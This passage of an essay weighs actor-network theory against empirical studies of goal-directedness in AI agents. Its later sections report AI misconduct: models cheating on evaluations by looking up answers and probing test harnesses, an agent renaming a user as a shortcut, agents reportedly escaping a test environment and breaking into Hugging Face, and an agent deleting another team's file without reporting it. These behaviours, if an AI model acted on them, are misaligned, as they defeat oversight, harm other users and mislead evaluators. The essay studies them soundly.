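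1. The system must be an individual, so the observer has to draw a boundary around it. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person wielding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. A boundary around a learning program could enclose its whole neural network and random number generator, or only the network's last few layers. Moving the boundary can change which policy is best.
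2. The system must be the source of its action. A bird flapping its wings seems to meet this condition, while a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. Kenton and colleagues' procedure could help to settle less obvious cases, but its answer depends on which variables are in the causal model.
3. The system must have a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. If every outcome is worth zero, any behavior at all is optimal. The observer needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to exclude such cases.
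4. The system must adapt. A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs but always responds in the same way to the same input, so whether it is adaptive depends on which changes in behavior count.

They call these four choices together a *reference frame*. Since judging whether a system has agency requires all four, they conclude that agency is frame-dependent.

The mouse that tosses a coin illustrates the first choice, since its MEG for following the coin is 0 if the coin is part of the mouse and 0.69 if the coin is something the mouse observes.

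Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work. Their conclusion covers every system, but some of their supporting claims are narrower. For example, they say that in some cases the choice of variables decides whether a model contains an agent. Other systems could still get the same classification under every sensible frame.

Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which seems wrong for at least some of them. If a causal model leaves out the cheese, a certain square looks like the mouse's goal, but when the cheese is moved, the mouse learns to go elsewhere. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that researchers might choose frames by how well the frames predict or explain, and a choice that can fail by that standard is not arbitrary.

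### Looking for goals from outside and inside

Rajcic and Søgaard describe a dilemma for anyone who wants to measure goals. Some researchers follow Dennett and treat a goal as whatever best explains a system's behavior. But different goals may explain it equally well, and on Dennett's view nothing else makes one of them the true goal. A score from measuring goals this way then describes how well a formal model fits the system, and a different model could give a different score.

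Other researchers assume that goals are internal states that cause behavior, and look for them inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard object that two systems can pursue the same goal through very different internal states. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse may search for cheese while aware only that it is searching for something yellow, and an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus even if she does not know they are the same.

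Rajcic and Søgaard support this objection with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks do not encode goals directly, though they admit that the classifiers may be at fault.

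The experiment is weak evidence about goals. The networks only sorted points into two groups, so it is doubtful that they had goals. Xu and Rivera, whose method Rajcic and Søgaard criticize, looked at a model's internal activity rather than its raw weights. A researcher could probably have told the two kinds of network apart by giving them points from both tasks and seeing which points each sorted correctly. What a network had learned could be a fact about the network even if it was hard to read from its weights.

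Rajcic and Søgaard are less skeptical in their positive proposal than their title suggests. They recommend watching AI systems in realistic simulations, alongside other agents, for features such as persistence under changing constraints. Flint looks for something very similar when he perturbs a system, so their proposal keeps a large part of the optimization-based approach. They are also open to treating existing measures as useful tools, if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

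### What depends on a frame can still be measured

A passenger walks toward the front of a train at 1 meter per second while the train travels at 30. Her velocity is 1 meter per second relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the platform. Both are valid measurements, and neither is her one true velocity, but it would still be wrong to say she moves at 5 meters per second relative to the carriage.

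Agency can therefore depend on a frame and still be real and measurable. Abel and colleagues say that any *measurement* of agency has to be relative to a frame, which assumes that such measurements are possible. Dependence on a frame also doesn't make something a matter of opinion. *Wigner's Frame* (2025), a paper on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, describes a view on which quantum states are relative to reference frames but "not subjective", and observers who share a frame presumably have access to the same facts.

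*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* applies similar reasoning to agency. Its test requires an analyst to specify what counts as outside the system, which patterns to treat as objects and how far ahead to look. Results are comparable only between analysts who make the same choices, and if those analysts get different answers, at least one of them is wrong.

A prediction made within a frame can also fail. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) gives the example of lawyers in the *Mata* case, who expected that an AI system that "knew" legal citations would not make them up, but it did. The paper explains that the system was optimizing for likely sequences of words, not for truth. By treating the system as a careful researcher, the lawyers attributed a goal to it, and they would have been just as wrong if everyone at their firm had agreed.

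The comparison with velocity has limits. Physicists can convert a measurement from one frame to another, in this case by adding the train's velocity (1 + 30 = 31). They also know what stays the same. If a door in the carriage is 10 meters ahead of the passenger, she reaches it after ten seconds in both frames, because relative to the platform she gains 31 − 30 = 1 meter on it every second. According to *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (2025), describing observers formally has these same two benefits. It shows how to translate between their measurements and which features do not depend on the observer.

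Abel and colleagues offer no such rule for agency. The mouse scores 0.69 when the coin is outside the boundary, but to find its score when the coin is inside, we have to go back to the full model and calculate again. Wherever we draw the boundary, though, the coin still lands heads, the mouse still goes right and, if the cheese is there, the mouse still gets it. If someone then moves the cheese, every frame has to allow for what the mouse does next. A frame that makes this hard to predict is worse for that purpose, whereas the platform and the carriage are equally good frames for velocity.

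### Who chooses the frame?

The relational side's best reply is that somebody has to choose the frame, and that the choice can serve some people better than others. For example, a driver doing 60 in a 30 zone is at rest relative to the car but is still speeding, because the limit applies to speed relative to the road. Legislators chose that frame to protect people standing on the road. Once the frame is chosen, the speed a radar gun measures does not depend on what the legislators or the driver think.

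People still disagree about where to draw the boundary of an agent when AI systems are involved. Timaite and Castelle compare a person who walks, a person who drives, and a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car designed by an outside company. If the self-driving car hits someone, one could draw the boundary around the car, around the car and the person in it, or around a system that includes the company. The company has a reason to prefer a boundary that leaves it out. Measuring how well the car steers can't settle the question, because it may steer equally well under all three descriptions.

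Lawyers face the same choice when they count AI systems. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal construct, the "A-corp", for identifying AI systems so that the law can assign liability. But the paper defines agents by their goals, as things whose complex behavior tends to bring about particular states of affairs. It therefore combines a social decision about where one agent ends with a testable claim about behavior.

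Sociologists can study how people make such choices. *Reassembling Agency* (2025), which draws on ANT, uses the verb "agencing" for how scientists debate and arrange what people and machines do. *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model* (2025) deliberately widens the boundary to include the human workers, technology companies and environmental factors behind a language model. A team may have good technical reasons to test only the model, but it could then overlook a company that keeps changing the model's instructions.

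This reply shows that an accurate measurement of agency can still answer a question that suits one party, but it does not show that the measurement only expresses that party's interests. Legislators can define speed as speed relative to the road, for example, without having any say in how fast a particular car is going.

### Where the conflict is real

The dispute over the network claim is about what a component keeps when its surroundings change. If the porter moves to a hotel with different doors, guests and managers and soon finds ways to keep the new door shut, something that belongs to the porter has survived the change of network. Callon and Law hold that the properties of things are not fixed and emerge in interaction. Anyone who tests for goals can agree if this means only that the porter will need new methods and new allies, but not if it means that nothing survives the move.

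Optimization-based definitions conflict with the claim about attribution because they imply that steering can increase or decrease while everyone's opinion of the system stays the same. Without telling anyone, a developer could improve a program's ability to find new routes to a result. The program would then reach the result more often when someone blocked the usual route. Timaite and Castelle can refuse to call this increase in steering an increase in agency, but they cannot call it nonsensical.

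The hardest conflict is with Rajcic and Søgaard, who hold that several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts successfully. Suppose the manager has been in the lobby every day of the winter, and the porter has always shut the door. The porter may want the door shut, or may only want to please the manager. Both descriptions fit the porter's behavior so far. Someone who believes goals can be measured would say that the porter already has one disposition or the other, and that at most one description will fit the first day the manager stays at home.

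*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* explains that this matters for AI because good behavior becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems become more capable. A system with other aims may behave well as a means to them. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept that there is a fact about what such a system would do unobserved, and deny only that a goal score taken under observation reveals it. That is a reasonable doubt about a score based on one setting. Testing the system when it does not know it is being observed could resolve the doubt, just as the manager could test the porter by taking a day off without revealing that it was a test.

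## Arguments from actor-network theory about AI agency

If a chatbot counts as an actant in actor-network theory (ANT), it does not follow that it is dangerous, that it is no more special than a door closer, or that it cannot have goals because many other things contribute to what it does. ANT can seem to support all three conclusions, and each argument gets something right, but each also depends on a step that the actant test does not justify.

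### From influence to risk

1. Anything that makes a difference to what others do is an agent.
2. AI systems make a difference to what others do.
3. Therefore, AI systems are agents in the sense that matters for risk.

The premises establish only that AI systems are agents in ANT's sense, and whether that sense matters depends on the risk. In 2010, trading programs reacting to one another contributed to a stock market crash of about a trillion dollars. Regulators who want to prevent another crash need to know how such programs affect one another, and it matters little whether any of them has a goal. The conclusion is reasonable for accidents like this. It does not follow for the risk that a system will work around attempts to stop it, because most things that make a difference never do that, and passing the actant test barely raises the probability that a system has a goal.

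Gian Maria Campedelli, who uses the crash as an example in *A Criminology of Machines*, comes close to this argument but does not infer goals from influence. He draws on ANT to ask criminologists to stop treating AI only as a tool and to recognize AI agents as "integral social entities". He defines AI agency by three criteria from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. He divides agency into computational, social and legal dimensions. The social dimension is almost the actant test, since it requires only the ability to "produce tangible effects and alter relationships", without consciousness or intent. The computational dimension requires more, including making decisions and carrying out complex plans without continuous instruction. He also concedes that explaining machine crime with theories about people presupposes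 that machines have something like agency and intentionality, "assumptions that are far from settled".

His case is weakest where he claims that current systems meet the three criteria. Part of his evidence is that many people now use AI agents, but wide use is a sign of influence rather than autonomy or adaptability. Pocket calculators, which have neither quality, also became widely used.

Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) point out in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* that the criteria also leave out goals. A phone keyboard learns its owner's favorite words, suggests them without supervision and so affects what they write. It arguably meets all three criteria, but if the owner turns the suggestions off, it does not look for another way to get a word typed. Wissuchek and Zschech therefore add a fourth condition, that goals or objectives guide the system's behavior.

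The omission matters for another of Campedelli's examples, in which pricing programs in Germany's gasoline market learned to keep prices high together. ANT is well suited to explaining how this happened, because no single program could have done it. But a regulator who bans one method of coordinating prices also needs to know whether the programs would find another, and none of the three criteria tests for that.

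### If everything is an actant

1. Everything that makes a difference is an actant.
2. AI systems are actants in the same way as door closers and speed bumps.
3. Therefore, there is nothing special about AI agency.

Nobody seems to have defended this argument in print, though someone could easily arrive at it. Latour's remark that "a difference is not a divide" counts against it. Campedelli starts from the same theory and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He writes that ANT treats all entities as equally important for analysis, but calls today's AI agents "completely different entities" from the statistical programs that criminologists are used to.

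Even if everything shares one property, it is a mistake to infer that nothing has a rarer one. Everything in a kitchen has a temperature, but only some things are hot enough to burn a toddler. AI systems and speed bumps both make a difference to what happens, but some AI systems may also steer toward goals, which speed bumps do not.

The argument is right that AI is not the first technology to affect people. The telephone also changed how people work and talk, so anyone who calls AI unprecedented for that reason would need to explain how it differs.

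Treating all actants alike would also lead to poor regulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose a scale of autonomy for AI agents, modeled on one engineers use for driverless cars. It starts with systems that can act only as the person in charge dictates. They warn that without such a scale, regulators may apply the same standards to very different systems, needlessly restricting some and leaving dangerous gaps in the oversight of others.

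### From shared action to no goals

1. An AI system can act only together with people, tools and institutions.
2. What many participants do together is not the work of any one of them.
3. Therefore, no AI system can pursue a goal of its own.

Callon and Law conclude that a laboratory director's strategy belongs to his whole network. The closest argument about AI is in *Beyond Personhood* (Dai 2024), which draws on political philosophy rather than ANT. Dai concludes that in ethically significant matters we should view AI "not as an agent but as the outcome of *political* processes", meaning contests between the wills of different people.

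Dai's conclusion is narrower than the one above. It denies only that AI systems are *ethical* agents. Dai allows that they may be "mechanistic" agents, which represent how things are, have a state that specifies how things should be, and act to make them that way. A robot arm told to move a bowl to the sink could qualify. The arm would then have a goal, even though many people's decisions went into building it and giving it the task.

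The second premise is the weak point, because agency in the whole is not evidence against agency in the parts. Two movers carrying a piano downstairs do something that neither could do alone, but each still steers around the banister. Similarly, Miehling and colleagues argue that groups of AI agents, people and tools can have a collective agency that none of the parts has, but they also attribute varying degrees of agency to the parts.

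The phrase "of its own" is also ambiguous. Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in choosing means from autonomy in choosing ends. A courier does not choose the addresses but finds another route if a street is closed. Current AI systems mostly get their tasks from people, so in one sense their goals are not their own. But the worry about resources and resistance applies even to systems that choose only the means, because a system can go to harmful lengths for a goal that someone else gave it.

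### Who else took part?

ANT is more useful for deciding what to examine. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes an AI agent's owner, principal and delegator. The *owner* keeps the agent running and can shut it down, the *principal* is the person or organization it acts for, and the *delegator* assigns it a particular task. These may all be different. For example, a company may run an agent that acts for a customer, while another program assigns the task. An ANT researcher would also examine the tools, documents and automatic checks that affected the result.

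An experiment that Miehling and colleagues cite shows why this helps. An AI agent in a simulated workplace could not find a user it was looking for, so it gave another user that person's name. An account that mentioned only the agent would miss the software that made the renaming possible. Restricting who may rename users would have prevented this shortcut, and we don't need a theory of the agent's goals to see that. But we cannot tell from a list of participants whether the agent would then have tried something else.

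The list also helps prevent crediting a model with other people's work. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) reports tests in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some looked up solutions that other people had published. For some models, the pass rate was as much as five times the rate of honest solutions. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports cheating in all its capability evaluations and notes that a model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited the task.

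Blame can also be misplaced. Campedelli imagines a fraud in which one AI agent searches social media for likely victims, a second wins their trust, a third obtains their passwords and a fourth moves the money. An investigator who looked only at the fourth agent would miss the other three and the people who set all four to work.

### Do models use the abilities they have?

A list of participants cannot show what any of them is aiming at. Tom Everitt and colleagues looked for evidence of that in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, where they scored models against their own abilities:

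goal-directedness = (actual − random) ÷ (what its abilities allow − random)

Suppose the goal is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Stacking two random blocks gives 15 cm on average, and the model's abilities would allow 17 cm. If the model builds towers of 16.5 cm, it scores (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75. A program that always stacked two random blocks would score 0, but it would still pass the actant test because it makes a difference to the tower's height.

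The difficult part is estimating how well a model could perform if it fully used its abilities. In this task, the blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall and each measurement has a typical error of about 10%, but the model may measure as often as it likes. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that makes errors of the same size and stacks the two blocks with the tallest estimated heights. If the real model built lower towers than the simulated builder, it was not using all of its measuring ability.

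There were four tasks:

- *Information gathering* was the two-block tower.
- *Cognitive effort* meant dividing blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute* meant also building those two towers, while the program running the test replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted a passage from Wikipedia as a distraction.
- The *combined* task was the same, except that the model had to measure the blocks first.

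In March and April 2025, the researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results could not rule out that they were fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

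A model might do worse on larger tasks because it loses track in long conversations. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so conversation length was not the main problem. The measure also reflected more than ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers as instructed, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them, so its score for that task was low.

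The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. In one version of the tower task, the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", and in another they told it that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement raised its performance and discouragement lowered it, but even with encouragement it performed far below what its abilities allowed.

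These results cover only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and skipping a measurement could be a way of pursuing that goal. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model has no goals, and a safety researcher would worry most about goals that nobody put in the prompt. The models are also several generations old, so the method should carry over to newer ones better than the scores do.

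### A key with no door

Another way to look for a goal is to change what an action accomplishes. Raghu Arghal and colleagues did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, a model OpenAI released in 2025. They gave the model a map of a grid with walls, and it had to reach a goal square one step at a time.

They first changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by mirroring them, rotating them by 90 degrees, flipping them along the diagonal, and swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. A mouse that always goes left would do badly after the start and goal were swapped, so the result rules out the simplest kind of habit.

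In other grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. It always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which no longer had a use, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. This test resembles the check that Kenton and colleagues use to separate a goal from a means.

Some attraction to the key remained, however. In the grids without a door, 75% of the model's wrong moves were toward the key. In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in identical grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). This may be because keys are usually worth having in the texts it learned from. "It wants to reach the goal square" therefore describes this model well but not perfectly.

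Arghal and colleagues could also use the model's internal activity to reconstruct a rough map of where the model was and where the goal lay, and the model's moves broadly agreed with that map. Such a map helps to distinguish a model that is heading for the wrong place from one that represents the right place in the wrong location.

### Consistent and scattered errors

If a model steers toward the wrong goal, its failures should have something in common. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether they do. They gave models the same question or task at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

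error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 for a model whose error comes entirely from variance.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Longer tasks tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same science question. Errors were more incoherent in attempts with more reasoning than usual, although accuracy was about the same.

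Making models larger had mixed effects. In larger Qwen3 models, errors were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more scattered on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curve. They found that as these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so the models learned the right target faster than they learned to reach it reliably. They conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failure will probably look more like an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

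This is good evidence against the view that every failure serves some hidden plan, but a high incoherence score on the software repairs cannot rule out rare, deliberate failures. The measure counts each test of the code as 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. If a model's code passes a certain test in nine attempts out of ten, its average is 0.9, so bias² is 0.01, variance is 0.09 and incoherence is 0.09 ÷ 0.10 = 0.9. Incoherence on any single test equals the pass rate, so a model that deliberately sabotaged one attempt in ten would also score 0.9. This relationship does not explain why errors became more incoherent on longer tasks, since a lower pass rate on a single test means less incoherence.

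Consistent errors are not proof of a goal. A person can misspell "separate" the same way every time without intending to. The method also needs a known right answer and is therefore unsuitable for finding goals that nobody has specified. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their tasks rewarded the right thing. They worry that when developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors will dominate as models improve.

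### Closing off a shortcut

Rewarding the wrong thing can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Studying reward hacking can show what models do when someone forbids a shortcut.

Kouremetis had the 22 models attempt each task once under each of three sets of instructions. The first set didn't mention cheating. The second told the models to solve the task legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The strictest also listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% under the first set to 8.5% under the strictest. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and the instructions increased cheating in four models.

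The kind of cheating also changed, from searching the web toward probing the systems that ran the test. This looks like what alignment researchers mean by steering, because use of one route rose after another was closed. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the shift is a total over many models and tasks. The models that searched the web may have obeyed while others that had always probed the systems carried on. Telling these explanations apart would require following the same model on the same task. The large fall in cheating also has more than one possible explanation, since a model's goal might be to follow instructions or only to avoid failing.

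In July 2026, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents, the faulty test environment and Hugging Face's servers all made a difference to what happened, so all are actants. But only the agents got past a barrier to reach something beyond it. We can't tell from a single incident whether they were after the answers, a high score or something else, and those goals would lead to different behavior the next time.

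### From 0.8% to 62.8%

The newest results show how much two systems can differ even when both are actants. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios use 11 environments and that cheating includes tampering with the scorer and overstepping a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

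These are some of the rates, including figures from Faisal and InternetUA:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

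Every model in the table makes a difference to the tasks it works on, so they all pass the actant test. Yet the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and even among models from one developer, rates range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Anyone choosing a model to look after a company's files would want to know about these differences.

However, the cheating rate does not measure goal-directedness. A model may never cheat because it is determined to do the job properly, or because it gives up at the first difficulty. A model that cheats often may be pursuing a high score or may be careless, and either could explain why the agent deleted the other team's file.

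An average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model could reach about 63% by cheating in most runs of every scenario, or by always cheating in sixteen scenarios and never in the other nine. The second pattern would be more informative, because someone could compare the two groups of scenarios to work out what triggered the cheating. They could then remove the shortcut from the sixteen and see whether the model did the work, gave up or looked for another way to cheat.
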